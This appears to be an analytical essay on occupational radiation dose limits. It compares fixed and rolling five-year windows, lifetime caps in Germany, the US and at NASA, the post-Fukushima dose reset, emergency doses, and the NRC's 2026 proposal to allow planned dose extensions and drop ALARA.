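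The word "defined" matters because a fixed block protects workers only if the regulator sets its dates in advance. Suppose a worker receives 40 mSv in each of three successive years, or 120 mSv altogether. A five-year cycle can start in any of five years, and three of these choices put all the high years in the same block, which is a breach. The other two split the dose into 40 mSv in one block and 80 mSv in another, neither of which is a breach. An employer who could choose the cycle afterwards would always pick one of those two.

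Setting the same dates for everyone prevents that, but it also resets every worker's dose total on the same day. A regulator could instead start each worker's block on the day that person first did radiation work. An employer then couldn't schedule a big job around one reset for the whole crew, although each worker would still have a reset date.

### The cost of a rolling window

To apply a rolling limit, an employer always needs a worker's doses for the current year and the previous four. With fixed blocks, the employer needs only the doses since the current block began. The number of earlier years to check rises from none in the first year of a block to four in the fifth, and averages two.

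In Canada, a nuclear worker must give an employer, on request, their dose record for the current one-year and five-year periods. A new five-year period began in January 2026, so someone hired in December 2025 had almost five years of doses to report, whereas someone hired a month later had none from before the new year. If a bankrupt contractor loses a year of dosimeter readings, the gap affects every calculation under a rolling limit until that year leaves the window. Under a fixed limit, it may stop mattering within months, when a new period begins.

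Five-year totals are hardest to calculate for workers who change employers, because no single company has all their dose records. For contractors, ICRP asks the employer and the plant operators to cooperate so that earlier doses count towards the limits. A worker's own account is a poor substitute for a record, because someone who reports a high dose may lose the job.

National registers solve much of this problem. Canadian employers must use a licensed dosimetry service for anyone with a reasonable probability of receiving more than 5 mSv in a year. They give the service the worker's social insurance number, date and place of birth and any previous surname, presumably so that it can match records when a worker changes name or job. The doses then go to the National Dose Registry at the federal health department, according to the Radiation Safety Institute of Canada. The Hiroshima Peace Media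 Center's *Gray area* describes a central register in Japan that covers all nuclear power plant workers. Researchers use it to study cancer deaths among about 200,000 people who registered between 1990 and 1998, so the records outlast any five-year block.

This weakens the practical case for fixed blocks in both countries, since they already collect the data that a rolling window needs and can easily add up a different set of years. Where no register exists, a fixed block is easier to defend, because a rolling limit that nobody can calculate may protect workers less than a weaker limit that employers check.

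The stricter rule is also harder on workers. After a year of 45 mSv, a rolling window always leaves a worker just 55 mSv for the next four years. With fixed blocks, the restriction lasts four years if the high dose comes in the first year of a block, but ends at once if it comes in the last. A contractor facing four restricted years has a strong motive to hide doses.

Fixed blocks also make it simpler to manage someone who has already exceeded the limit. According to passages quoted by MHLW, ICRP suggested in 1997 that such a worker might continue under a temporary limit proportional to the time left in the block. If three years remained, the temporary limit would be three-fifths of 100 mSv, or 60 mSv. A rolling window has no end date, so a regulator would need another formula. ICRP also said that emergency doses should not compromise a worker's further employment with radiation, which is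 hard to reconcile with strict use of either method.

### The reset at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government temporarily raised the dose limit for emergency work there from 100 to 250 mSv. By the end of February 2016, 46,758 people had worked at the plant since the accident, with an average accumulated dose of 12.75 mSv, according to another instalment of the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Gray area*. Of these, 174 had exceeded 100 mSv.

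Those 174 people had used up the five-year allowance for normal work. The Japan Times (2016) reported that 150 of them worked for the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and 24 for subcontractors. TEPCO moved its employees to other divisions under a government directive. The five-year term ended in March 2016, and from 1 April they could return to the plant. TEPCO still employed 129 of them. It said it hoped experienced people would come back to help dismantle the plant, but that it would not push them.

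In practice, the reset removed few dangerous doses from the count. A five-year block ending in March 2016 would have started on 1 April 2011, three weeks after the earthquake, and much of the exposure came before that date. Adnkronos' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation*, which draws on TEPCO's data, reports 403 workers above 50 mSv in the fiscal year that ended on 31 March 2011 and 205 in the following year. Had employers applied the blocks mechanically, the doses from the first three weeks would have dropped out of the count almost immediately.

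The ministry prevented this. On 28 April 2011 it issued a notice asking employers to keep a worker's combined emergency and ordinary doses within 100 mSv for the five-year period. Its expert panel later treated the accident as part of the term that ended in March 2016. Workers with high doses from March 2011 therefore stayed away for about five years, as they would have under a rolling window. Someone who received most of their dose in late 2011 could return some months earlier than a rolling window would have allowed.

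The timing of the accident explains why the two methods gave such similar results. If the meltdowns had happened in March 2015, in the fourth year of the same block, the workers could have returned after one year instead of five. With fixed blocks, the length of a worker's break depends on the date of the accident, which has nothing to do with the worker's health.

Japan also stopped short of giving everyone a clean slate. For the 174 workers, the panel recommended individual five-year limits, based on what remained of a lifetime total of 1,000 mSv:

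$$\text{five-year limit} = 5 \times \frac{1000 - \text{dose so far}}{68 - \text{age}}$$

Employers round the result down to a multiple of 5 mSv, and the ordinary limit of 100 mSv applies if the result is higher. In one of the panel's examples, a 23-year-old with an accumulated dose of 600 mSv has a limit of 40 mSv. But the formula restricts few people with smaller totals. A worker aged 31 or older who had accumulated 250 mSv, the whole emergency allowance, would still have the full 100 mSv limit.

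Removing workers from radiation work until the end of a term can also leave a plant short of people. In 2011 this caused no serious problem at Japan's other plants, because most of the 174 were TEPCO employees. The panel worried that an operator with only a few plants might lose most of its staff in an emergency and be unable to run its reactors safely. For such cases it recommended letting essential staff above 100 mSv continue ordinary radiation work, as long as this work gave them no more than 5 mSv a year. Employers would have to count those doses when they set each worker's limit for the next term.

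Doses at Fukushima have since fallen so low that the counting method hardly matters there. TEPCO (2025) recorded an average of 2.08 mSv and a maximum of 16.82 mSv among 11,909 workers in the year to March 2025. The company also has its own target limit of 20 mSv a year, and a worker who stays below that cannot exceed 100 mSv in any five consecutive years. But the hardest work is still to come. According to CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, removing even a small fragment of melted fuel from one reactor involved unavoidably high doses (*TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*). If later stages push some workers well above 20 mSv a year, the date when the next block starts will matter again.

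## Lifetime caps and used-up allowances

A dose drops out of a rolling window after five years, but the cancer risk it adds remains. A lifetime cap counts every dose until the person retires. Germany has such a cap for everyone who works with radiation, and NASA has one for astronauts. American regulators once tied the limit on a worker's total dose to age.

An annual limit also implies a lifetime total, which is about 1,000 mSv for ICRP's average of 20 mSv a year, but nobody compares a worker's record with that total. Someone who received 20 mSv a year for 55 years would accumulate 1,100 mSv without exceeding any limit, and an overdose at age 25 does not change the dose the same person may receive at 50. Under an explicit lifetime cap, a worker whose total is already close to the cap can exceed it in a year that adds only 1 mSv.

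### The American age formula

Until the NRC revised its rules in 1991, the ordinary American limit was 1.25 rem (12.5 mSv) in a calendar quarter. An employer could let a worker receive up to 3 rem in a quarter if the worker's total dose from radiation work, in rem, stayed within

$$D \le 5\,(N - 18)$$

where $N$ is the worker's age in years. The permitted total was zero at 18 and grew by 5 rem with each birthday.

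Suppose a worker turned 30 with a total of 20 rem. The formula allowed 60 rem at that age, leaving 40 rem unused. The worker could then receive 3 rem every quarter, or 12 rem a year, for five years. At the end of that period, at age 34, the total would be 80 rem, the most the formula allowed. The 60 rem received over those five years equals 600 mSv, six times the maximum ICRP now recommends for a five-year period.

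The formula restricted only doses above the ordinary quarterly limit, so it was weaker than a true cap. A worker who had used up the whole allowance could still receive 1.25 rem a quarter.

A 1975 table from the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), an American advisory body, combines the same formula with two annual limits. OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure* reprints the table, which gives a "prospective" limit of 5 rem in any one year and a "retrospective" limit of 10 to 15 rem. Apparently, employers were meant to plan for 5 rem, but regulators would accept a higher dose discovered afterwards if the long-term total was within its limit.

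In 1991 the NRC replaced the quarterly limits and the formula with a limit of 5 rem a year. NRC's *§ 20.1201 Occupational dose limits for adults* (1991) still sets that limit, with a separate allowance for planned special exposures. The total a worker could legally accumulate by age 65 stayed the same, since 47 years at 5 rem and the formula both give 235 rem (2.35 Sv), but older workers could no longer receive 12 rem in a single year. When commenters asked why employers should keep recording cumulative doses that no longer had a limit, NRC (1991) replied that federal guidance still recommended keeping those records and giving them to the worker.

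### Ten millisieverts for each year of age

The NCRP later recommended a much lower total. Its guideline, from 1987, limits a worker's cumulative dose in mSv to

$$D \le 10\,N$$

together with a maximum of 50 mSv in any year. The NCRP kept both figures in 1993, when it had raised its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer for workers from 1.25% to 4% per sievert, according to Oncology Medical Physics' *NCRP-116*, a study guide for medical physicists.

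Because $N$ counts from birth, a worker who starts at 18 already has an allowance of 180 mSv. That worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the first four years, 20 mSv in the fifth, and then no more than 10 mSv a year. By age 65 the guideline allows a total of 650 mSv, compared with 940 mSv for someone who receives 20 mSv every year from 18. The guideline is therefore stricter than ICRP's advice over a full career but looser at the start, when it permits 200 mSv in four years.

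It is also generous to people who start late. Someone who first works with radiation at 50 could receive 50 mSv a year for 12 years. The medical argument for this is that an older worker has fewer years left in which a cancer can appear. But the rule gives employers a reason to choose older recruits for the jobs with the highest doses.

### Germany's career dose

Section 77 of Germany's Radiation Protection Act limits a worker's total effective dose over all calendar years to 400 mSv. *Limit values*, from the Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS), lists this cap beside the limits Germany shares with the rest of the European Union: 20 mSv a year, or up to 50 mSv with permission, as long as the five-year total stays within 100 mSv.

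A worker who receives 20 mSv every year reaches the 400 mSv cap after 20 years. Someone who started at 18 would have no allowance left by age 38, which is 27 years before retirement at 65. A worker permitted to receive 50 mSv in several years could reach the cap after 17 years, but no sooner, because the five-year total is also limited.

Germany introduced the cap in 1989, when its annual limit was still 50 mSv, so a worker who received that dose every year would have reached the cap in eight years. Pflugbeil (2001), in *Von der Aushöhlung des Grenzwertes „Berufslebensdosis“*, gives a critic's account of the decision. According to this account, new research had shown that radiation was more dangerous than regulators had thought, which called for lower limits. Pflugbeil says West Germany added a new kind of limit because it did not want to cut its annual limit without its European partners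 or cast doubt on its earlier assurances. The timing fits this account, since ICRP cut its own limit the following year, but Pflugbeil was arguing against a weakening of the cap and had no reason to present the government favourably.

Very few people have reached the cap. Rühm, Breckow and colleagues, in *Dose Limits for Occupational Exposure to Ionising Radiation and Genotoxic Carcinogens*, summarise the views of the SSK, the commission that advises the German government on radiation. Of about 1.4 million workers in the national dose register in 2012, 268 had a recorded total above 400 mSv, and they had received 90% of that dose before 2000. Among workers with any recorded dose, 95% had accumulated less than 10 mSv.

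### Astronauts

Astronauts can't avoid radiation by standing behind a wall, and a few long flights can expose them to more than most nuclear workers receive in a lifetime. NASA used to limit the resulting risk directly. The National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021) records that, under NASA's standard, an astronaut's planned career exposure must not carry more than a 3% risk of exposure-induced death from cancer "at a 95 percent confidence level". This meant that NASA compared the upper end of its uncertainty range with the 3% limit. An astronaut whose risk was estimated at 1% had no allowance left if the upper end of the range was 3%.

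The dose that carried this risk depended on age and sex, so the limits ranged from 180 to 700 mSv, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NAREM Backs NASA's Proposal to Update Radiation Exposure Limits for Astronauts*. Women had lower limits than men of the same age because, in NASA's model, the same dose gave them a higher cancer risk.

NASA has since replaced the risk limit with a dose limit. NASA's *Radiation Protection Technical Brief* (2023) requires an astronaut's career dose from spaceflight to stay below 600 mSv, regardless of age or sex. The limit was in the brief by December 2022 and remained in the December 2023 revision.

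AIHA (2021), an occupational health association, explains that NASA derived the number by calculating the mean risk of death for the most susceptible astronaut in its cancer model, a 35-year-old woman, and converting that risk into a dose. The limit rose from 180 to 600 mSv for the people who had the lowest limits and fell by 100 mSv for those who had the highest. Using the mean instead of the upper end of the range probably accounts for much of the increase.

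An astronaut would receive 600 millisieverts (mSv) in almost four years on the International Space Station, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *New radiation limits for astronauts could make spaceflight fairer*. A six-month stay therefore gives roughly 80 mSv. An astronaut can make seven such stays, for a total of 560 mSv, without exceeding the 600 mSv limit. Under the old rule, an astronaut with a limit of 180 mSv could have made two stays, and one with a limit of 700 mSv could have made eight.

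The European, Canadian and Russian space agencies allow up to 1,000 mSv over a career, according to TweakTown's *NASA lets male astronauts stay in space longer than females, but why?*. An astronaut would reach that limit after about 12 half-year stays on the space station.

### Equal risk or equal dose

According to Axios' *Equality in space through new radiation limits* (2021), the former astronaut Peggy Whitson said in 2013 that a woman could fly only 45 to 50% of the missions open to a man. She accepted that NASA was trying to equalise the risk, but said the result was discrimination. The National Academies agreed that NASA should adopt one limit for everyone.

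A common dose limit gives astronauts equal access to flights but may leave women with a higher risk, and the size of the difference is uncertain. Among survivors of the atomic bombings, each gray of radiation raised the rate of death from solid cancer by 60% in women and 28% in men. SSK (2023) cites these figures but advises against separate rules for the sexes on the ground. The percentages are increases over each sex's ordinary cancer rate, and the commission doubts that they mean twice the overall harm for women. Germany's cap is accordingly the same for both sexes.

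For astronauts, the choice between a common dose limit and separate limits for men and women seems to depend on how well they understand the risk and how freely they accept it. Astronauts are few, they have volunteered, and NASA can discuss the estimates with each one. An ordinary employer who gave women half the dose allowance of men would find it easier to hire men, so the case for a common limit is stronger for ordinary workers than for astronauts.

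The same question applies to age. The table shows the total dose, in mSv, that each rule allows by a given age for someone who starts at 18.

| Rule | Formula (mSv) | Age 30 | Age 45 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old US age formula | 50 × (age − 18) | 600 | 1,350 | 2,350 |
| NCRP guideline | 10 × age | 300 | 450 | 650 |
| German career dose | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| NASA career limit | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
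| Implied by 20 mSv a year | 20 × (age − 18) | 240 | 540 | 940 |

Workers often reach the annual limit before the lifetime cap. A German worker of 30 who has received 20 mSv every year has accumulated 240 mSv, well below the cap. A flat cap on its own counts a dose at age 20 the same as a dose at age 60, although a young worker has far longer to develop a cancer. The age formulas raise the allowance gradually, which protects young workers better, but they let an older worker use any unused allowance all at once.

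### ICRP's objections

ICRP rejected a lifetime dose limit in 1990 because it would be hard to interpret for people who do radiation work for only part of their careers, someone would have to decide what to do with workers who exceeded it, and short-term limits would still be necessary. ICRP also assumed in its risk estimates that workers received their doses fairly evenly over their working lives, so the estimates did not fit someone who used up a lifetime's allowance in a few years.

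The first and third objections apply mainly to a lifetime cap with no other limits. Germany also has annual and five-year limits, so someone who does radiation work for five years can't receive more than 100 mSv in that time.

The objection about employment is harder to answer. A pipe welder with 20 years' experience inside reactors may earn much less anywhere else. The employer who used up the welder's allowance may have gone out of business or switched to younger staff, so the welder and later employers bear the loss when the cap is reached. An employer who expects to keep someone for only three years has little reason to save that person's allowance for the thirty years after that.

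The SSK finds ICRP's objections "not fully convincing", partly because only about 0.02% of monitored workers have exceeded 400 mSv. Few people would therefore lose their jobs because of the cap, but it also protects few people, so the low number is about as good an argument against the cap as for it.

### What a cap adds

A better argument is that scientists can measure the risk at the cap but have to extrapolate to estimate the risk at 20 mSv, the annual limit. Rühm and colleagues estimate that 400 mSv adds about 4% to the risk of developing cancer, or 2% if deaths are counted, after adjustments for severity. A government deciding whether 4% over a working life is tolerable can therefore start from direct evidence.

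That figure could still be too low. In 2007 the SSK examined studies of people whose doses came close to 400 mSv within a relatively short part of their careers. Their cancer risk was higher than normal, and the SSK found no sign that each mSv harmed them less than it had harmed the bomb survivors, who received their doses at once. ICRP halves most of its cancer estimates for slow or low exposures, a reduction the SSK considers insufficiently justified. If the SSK is right, the risk at any given cap could be up to twice ICRP's estimate.

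A lifetime figure also makes it easier to compare radiation with other dangers at work. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, German rules set the highest tolerable risk at 4 in 1,000 over a working life. The career dose limit of 400 mSv permits a risk of about 4 in 100. Rühm and colleagues note that the comparison is somewhat unfair to radiation, because the chemical limits rely largely on animal experiments and apply to each substance separately. A worker who handles five carcinogens can therefore have five allowances, while the radiation cap covers all sources together. Even so, the tenfold gap is a good reason to ask whether 400 mSv is too high, and the SSK has encouraged the government to keep discussing the number.

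Some groups may yet come closer to the cap than nuclear workers do now. Aircrew, who receive cosmic radiation at altitude, could exceed 150 mSv over a 45-year career, and in individual cases 200 mSv. People in workplaces with high radon levels had accumulated a median of about 100 mSv after 13 years. The conversion from radon exposure to dose is uncertain, however, and better ventilation should lower the figure in future. In 2023 the SSK proposed considering a lifetime limit in the international system, alongside the annual and five-year limits.

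### Missing records

Enforcing a lifetime cap requires dose records for a worker's whole career, not just the last five years. The German register covers on average only about 92% of the time that people have worked with radiation. It also overstates some doses. According to Rühm and colleagues, a case-by-case check of the 268 workers recorded above 400 mSv would probably leave only about 130 to 150 who had really exceeded it. A clerical mistake in 1975 could therefore have led to someone losing their job in 1995.

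Regulators have to decide what to assume about gaps in a worker's dose records. Under the old American rules, employers had to assume that a worker had received the maximum dose during any period without records. For a 40-year-old with ten undocumented years, this could use up 50 of the 110 rem that the age formula allowed. The assumption protects the worker's health if the missing doses were high, but it unfairly reduces the remaining allowance of someone whose former employer merely lost the paperwork.

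Commenters complained to the NRC that such "fictitious" doses would also distort research. If the files show more radiation than people received, each unit of dose looks less harmful than it is. Under the 1991 rule, employers must record the gap without inventing a dose, and reduce the worker's limit for the current year by 1.25 rem for each missing quarter. Someone who changes jobs on 1 July without any records may receive up to 2.5 rem until the records turn up. Gaps from earlier years do not reduce the limit, because the United States no longer has a cumulative limit.

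Better records would remove much of this difficulty in Germany. The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau, zur Digitalisierung und zur weiteren Modernisierung* (2026), would replace the paper radiation passport with an electronic one and expand the national register to hold it, at a one-off cost of up to €2 million. This should help when workers change employers in future, but it can't recover doses that nobody recorded in the 1970s.

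### After the allowance runs out

When a German worker reaches the lifetime cap of 400 mSv, the authority may let them stay in the profession and receive up to 10 mSv more in each calendar year. It must first consult an authorised doctor, and the worker must consent in writing (gesetze.legal, *§ 77 StrlSchG*).

German workers with a measurable dose averaged about 0.5 mSv in 2012, so with this permission someone past the cap can still do nearly all radiation work. The permission addresses most of ICRP's concern about employment, but it turns the cap into a lower annual limit. The worker who reached 400 mSv at 38 could receive another 270 mSv by 65, for a total of 670 mSv, which is still well below the 940 mSv that 20 mSv a year would give.

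Written consent is a weaker safeguard than it seems when refusing means losing a job. The authority's permission is a stronger one, because the authority doesn't depend on the employer. It has to consult the doctor but doesn't need the doctor's approval.

NASA's 2021 proposal allowed a waiver above 600 mSv, combined with an assessment of the astronaut's individual cancer risk. TweakTown reports that the waiver might extend to 900 mSv. Astronauts with less than 300 mSv would need no individual assessment, and NASA expected all its active astronauts to fall between 300 and 600 mSv. Once a waiver is available, 600 mSv becomes the point at which NASA must explain its decision and ask for consent again. That can work for one exceptional flight, but if NASA planned a programme of long missions that each needed a waiver, the limit would do little to restrict exposure.

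### Emergency doses

The Japanese government raised its emergency limit at Fukushima to 250 mSv within days of the earthquake, while workers were already using up the old one. Six workers exceeded the higher limit, and the highest total was about 680 mSv, most of it from inhaled radioactive iodine. The government withdrew the higher limit for nearly all workers by the end of 2011. Since April 2016, Japanese rules have allowed 250 mSv in a severe nuclear emergency, so employers can now inform and train volunteers before an accident.

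Germany also sets its emergency levels in advance. Responders should stay below 100 mSv, or 250 mSv when saving lives or fighting a catastrophe. In exceptional cases a local commander may raise the level to 500 mSv, so a firefighter could receive more in one rescue than a nuclear worker is allowed over an entire career.

If emergency doses count towards a lifetime cap, people may lose ordinary work because they volunteered to save others, but if those doses are left out, the total no longer reflects the person's risk. The NCRP's newer guidance, Report 180, handles emergency workers separately from ordinary occupational exposure, according to Southeast Compact Commission's *NCRP Releases Guidance for Radiation Protection in the United States*. The individual limits that Japan's expert panel recommended for the 174 Fukushima workers seem better, because they count the emergency dose and still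 let most of the workers return to work.

### Replacing the workers

When a worker has used up their allowance, the employer can also bring in someone whose allowance is unused. This protects the first worker, but it may not reduce the collective dose, the sum of the doses of everyone who does the job.

Suppose maintenance at a plant exposes each member of a crew of 12 to 20 mSv a year. The collective dose is 240 person-mSv a year, or 9,600 over 40 years. Without a cap, the same crew could do the work for all 40 years and receive 800 mSv each. With a lifetime cap of 400 mSv, a second crew of 12 takes over after 20 years, and all 24 workers receive 400 mSv each. Under the linear no-threshold model, the cap halves each worker's risk but doubles the number of workers exposed, so the expected number of cancers is the same.

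New workers are often slower, which can raise the total dose, but replacing a crew after a long career adds much less than replacing it every year. If the second crew takes 10% longer in its first year, it adds 24 person-mSv, a trivial amount over 40 years. If the employer hired a new crew every year, the extra dose would recur each time and could reach 936 person-mSv.

Sharing the dose among more workers still makes sense, since a total risk that is tolerable when spread over 24 people may be too much for 12. But the employer should first look for a way to make the job less radioactive. A falling average dose doesn't prove that this has happened, because hiring more people also lowers the average. Regulators therefore need to track the collective dose as well, as the NRC does for each category of American licensee. The NRC also adjusts its averages for workers who move between sites. Without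 that adjustment, a welder who received 1 mSv at each of three plants would be counted as three people with 1 mSv each. In 2018, the adjusted average was 1.7 mSv among workers with a measurable dose.

### Lead over the dosimeters

Workers can also keep an allowance from running out by falsifying the record. In July 2012, Japanese newspapers reported that an executive of Build-Up, a subcontractor at Fukushima Daiichi, had told workers the previous December to cover their dosimeters with lead plates. He wanted lower readings so that they could keep working without reaching the annual limit of 50 mSv.

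The lead shielded the instrument but not the worker. If a cover stopped 30% of the radiation, a worker who had received 50 mSv would have a recorded dose of 35 mSv, and could receive about 21 mSv more before the reading reached 50 mSv. Anyone who later relied on that record, including the next employer, would underestimate the worker's dose.

The case involved an annual limit, which would have reset within months. A lifetime cap creates a stronger motive to cheat, because a worker who reaches it gets no new allowance the following year, and a false entry stays in the total permanently. Germany's permission for 10 mSv a year also helps, since people are more likely to report their doses honestly if a high total does not end their careers. Checks that don't depend on the worker or the employer would help more. A supervisor can compare the dosimeter readings of people who did the same job together,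 and should find out why if one is much lower than the rest.

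## Carrying unused dose forward

Most radiation workers finish each year with most of that year's allowance unused. Carry-over lets people use allowance left over from earlier periods. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a form of carry-over for American workers. Employers would be able to let someone with low recent doses receive up to 10 rem (100 mSv) in one year, twice the ordinary limit.

The proposal responds to Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to get nuclear reactors built faster. Trump wants American nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. He directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", fixed numbers that would be enough on their own to decide whether a dose is acceptable. The NRC concluded that science does not support such a limit for cancer, because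 nobody has established a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer. It proposed to keep the linear model, drop ALARA and let employers carry unused dose forward.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's press release *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh said that the agency's dose limits "remain unchanged". The proposed rules would keep the ordinary limit for workers at 5 rem a year, but employers could deliberately exceed it under much looser conditions than they can now.

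### Planned special exposures

The existing way to exceed the annual limit, a planned special exposure, dates from 1991. It allows an employer to bring a worker's dose for the year to 10 rem, twice the ordinary limit. The extra dose counts against a separate lifetime allowance of 25 rem, as do doses above the limit from accidents and emergencies. Low doses in ordinary years do not restore the allowance, so a worker who uses 5 rem of it at a time can do so only five times in a career.

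Nobody seems to have used this provision. The NRC has received none of the reports that employers must file after using it. The agency says employers avoid it because of the paperwork, which includes searching through a worker's lifetime dose history, and because the rule is described as a tool for exceptional circumstances. Employers instead put up shielding or divide the job among more people.

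Employers may also have had little need for higher doses. American workers with a measurable dose averaged 0.17 rem in 2018, about one-thirtieth of the 5 rem limit. The lack of any recorded use in thirty-five years doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it gives little reason to think the limit often interferes with necessary work.

### How the extension would work

The NRC calls its new process a planned occupational dose limit extension. Let $d_t$ be a worker's total dose in the current year, in rem, including the extension. The employer may authorise the extension only if

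$$d_t \le 10 \quad \text{and} \quad d_{t-4} + d_{t-3} + d_{t-2} + d_{t-1} + d_t \le 25$$

The 25 rem equals five years of dose at the ordinary limit. The count covers the current year and the preceding four, so the window rolls forward one year at a time.

The employer must approve the extension in writing before the worker exceeds 5 rem, tell the worker about the purpose, the expected dose and the risks, and keep a record. The employer can't use the extension for minors, workers who have declared a pregnancy, or workers whose dose records for the five years are incomplete. The limits for the skin and single organs would also double for the year, but the limit for the lens of the eye would not, because the NRC considers the risk of cataracts too uncertain.

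Suppose a worker received 1 rem in each of the previous four years and has received 1 rem so far this year. The five-year total is 5 rem, which leaves 20 rem unused. But the annual limit is 10 rem, so the employer can authorise only 9 more this year.

Nearly everyone will have received no more than 15 rem over the preceding four years, an average of 3.75 rem a year, and for them the 10 rem ceiling is the tighter restriction. For a typical American worker, the new rule would in practice be an annual limit of 10 rem that requires some paperwork.

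### When the total passes 25 rem

The table shows the highest dose that the proposed text seems to allow the same worker in each of four more years. The first extension is in year 5.

| Year | Highest dose (rem) | Basis | Latest five years (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | extension | 14 |
| 6 | 10 | extension | 23 |
| 7 | 5 | ordinary limit | 27 |
| 8 | 5 | ordinary limit | 31 |
| 9 | 5 | ordinary limit | 35 |

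In year 6 the worker can receive a second extension, because the five-year total is only 23 rem. In year 7 the worker can receive 5 rem, even though the preceding four years total 22 rem and the 25 rem test would allow only 3 more. The test applies only when an employer authorises an extension, and a dose within the ordinary limit doesn't require one.

The proposed text supports this reading. It provides that the dose from an extension is "not to be considered in controlling future occupational dose" under the ordinary limits, although it counts when an employer considers another extension. This clause makes more sense for planned special exposures, which have their own lifetime limit, than for a dose that the worker is supposed to have saved up from earlier years. The NRC's definition of an extension requires the five-year total to stay within the limits, but this appears to restrict the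 extension itself, not ordinary work in later years.

ASNT, a professional society for materials inspectors, including industrial radiographers, repeats a simpler summary from NPR, in which a worker could receive up to 10 rem in a year if the dose over five years stays within 25 rem. The NRC describes its own safeguard in similar terms. If the NRC intends that limit, the final rule could apply the 25 rem test to all work in the four years after an extension. The worker in the table could then receive 3 rem in year 7 and 1 rem in each of years 8 and 9.

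Few workers would receive the doses in the table. The gap still matters because the five-year total is the NRC's main reason for calling a dose of 10 rem in one year acceptable.

### ICRP's design with higher numbers

ICRP's five-year average is also a kind of carry-over, since low doses in some years allow higher ones in others. ICRP allows 10 rem over five years and no more than 5 rem in any one year. The worker with 1 rem a year could therefore receive 4 rem more this year under ICRP's advice, compared with 9 rem more under the extension. A single year at 10 rem would use up ICRP's five-year allowance, and the 35 rem in the table is three and a half times that allowance.

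The NRC's design would let the dose in a single year reach twice the ordinary limit, which is proportionally less than the two and a half times the average that ICRP allows. The permitted doses would still be higher under the NRC's design because its ordinary limit is 5 rem a year, whereas ICRP limits the average to 2 rem.

The NRC has considered lowering that starting point. In 2008 its staff recommended moving closer to ICRP's advice, but in 2012 the commissioners refused to let them prepare a case for a lower limit for workers. The NRC ended the wider revision in 2016, after commenters mostly doubted that the safety benefits justified the cost. The 2026 proposal would introduce multi-year averaging without the lower limit that ICRP paired with it.

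The two designs also treat planning differently. ICRP leaves its higher maximum mostly for surprises, whereas an extension is planned by definition.

### The argument for using old allowances

The NRC argues that regulators set annual limits to restrict the dose over a lifetime, and use yearly figures because lifetime dose is impractical to measure. On this view, 5 rem is one year's share of a lifetime total rather than a threshold between safe and dangerous doses. A worker whose past doses were below the limit has taken less risk than the regulator was willing to accept. The NRC concludes that the unused dose "could be safely used" if the employer has a sound process for deciding and the average over several years stays within bounds.

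Some of this is right. Nothing special happens to the body at 5 rem, and tissue reactions are unlikely even at 10. The worker with four years at 1 rem and one at 10 would receive 14 rem in total, while current law already lets a worker receive 25 rem over five years, at 5 rem a year. The NRC estimates 5 deaths per 10,000 people for each rem, so the added risk of fatal cancer is 0.7% from 14 rem and 1.25% from 25 rem. Anyone who accepts the current limit can't easily object to the 14 rem on grounds of cancer risk alone.

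The extension would also raise the maximum legal dose over a career only slightly. Leaving aside planned special exposures, a worker at the limit from 18 to 65 can now accumulate 235 rem. Under the proposal, the same worker could accumulate 245 rem, by receiving 10 rem in each of the first two years and 5 in each of the other 45.

The NRC's account of where the limit came from is less convincing. ICRP's figure of 2 rem did come from a lifetime total, but the American limit of 5 rem is older. The NRC explains elsewhere in the same proposal that its 1991 rule was meant to make the risk of death from radiation work roughly equal to that in other industries. That was ICRP's 1977 argument, which relied on workers averaging only about 0.5 rem a year. If employers treat the difference between 0.5 and 5 rem as a reserve, they weaken the justification for the limit.

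To divide a lifetime total into yearly amounts, the NRC would first have to choose the total. The current limit implies a total of 235 rem, which is about what ICRP rejected as too high in 1990.

Measuring lifetime dose also seems practical. Germany adds up the doses of every monitored worker, though with gaps, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires employers to look into a worker's past doses for planned special exposures. In 2006 the NRC proposed that employers no longer have to try to obtain cumulative dose records except for those exposures, so part of the difficulty may come from its own choices about which records to require.

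A five-year record is also a poor guide to lifetime risk. Suppose one worker received 4 rem a year for 20 years and then 1 rem a year for four, for a total of 84 rem. A second worker has received only 4 rem in their career, all in the last four years. Both could now receive the same 10 rem. In Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of ICRP, says that a dose above 5 rem in one year does not necessarily concern her, but that she doesn't see how the NRC can extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure.

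### Removing ALARA

The NRC acknowledges that doses are low largely because of practices based on ALARA. The same proposal would remove the ALARA requirement and let employers use the dose allowance left unused because of those practices.

In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Nieh compares ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule to drive "as slow as reasonably achievable", which might mean 50, 45 or 25. He says this uncertainty makes it hard to design reactors. The NRC argues that in practice the word "reasonably" no longer limits what is expected, so employers feel obliged to use any available method of reducing dose, however small the reduction.

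The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which higher expected doses trigger more precautions. Above 0.1 rem a year, workers must have radiation training. Above 0.5 rem, employers must monitor each person's dose. Above 5 rem, an employer needs an extension or a planned special exposure. These steps mostly repeat existing requirements.

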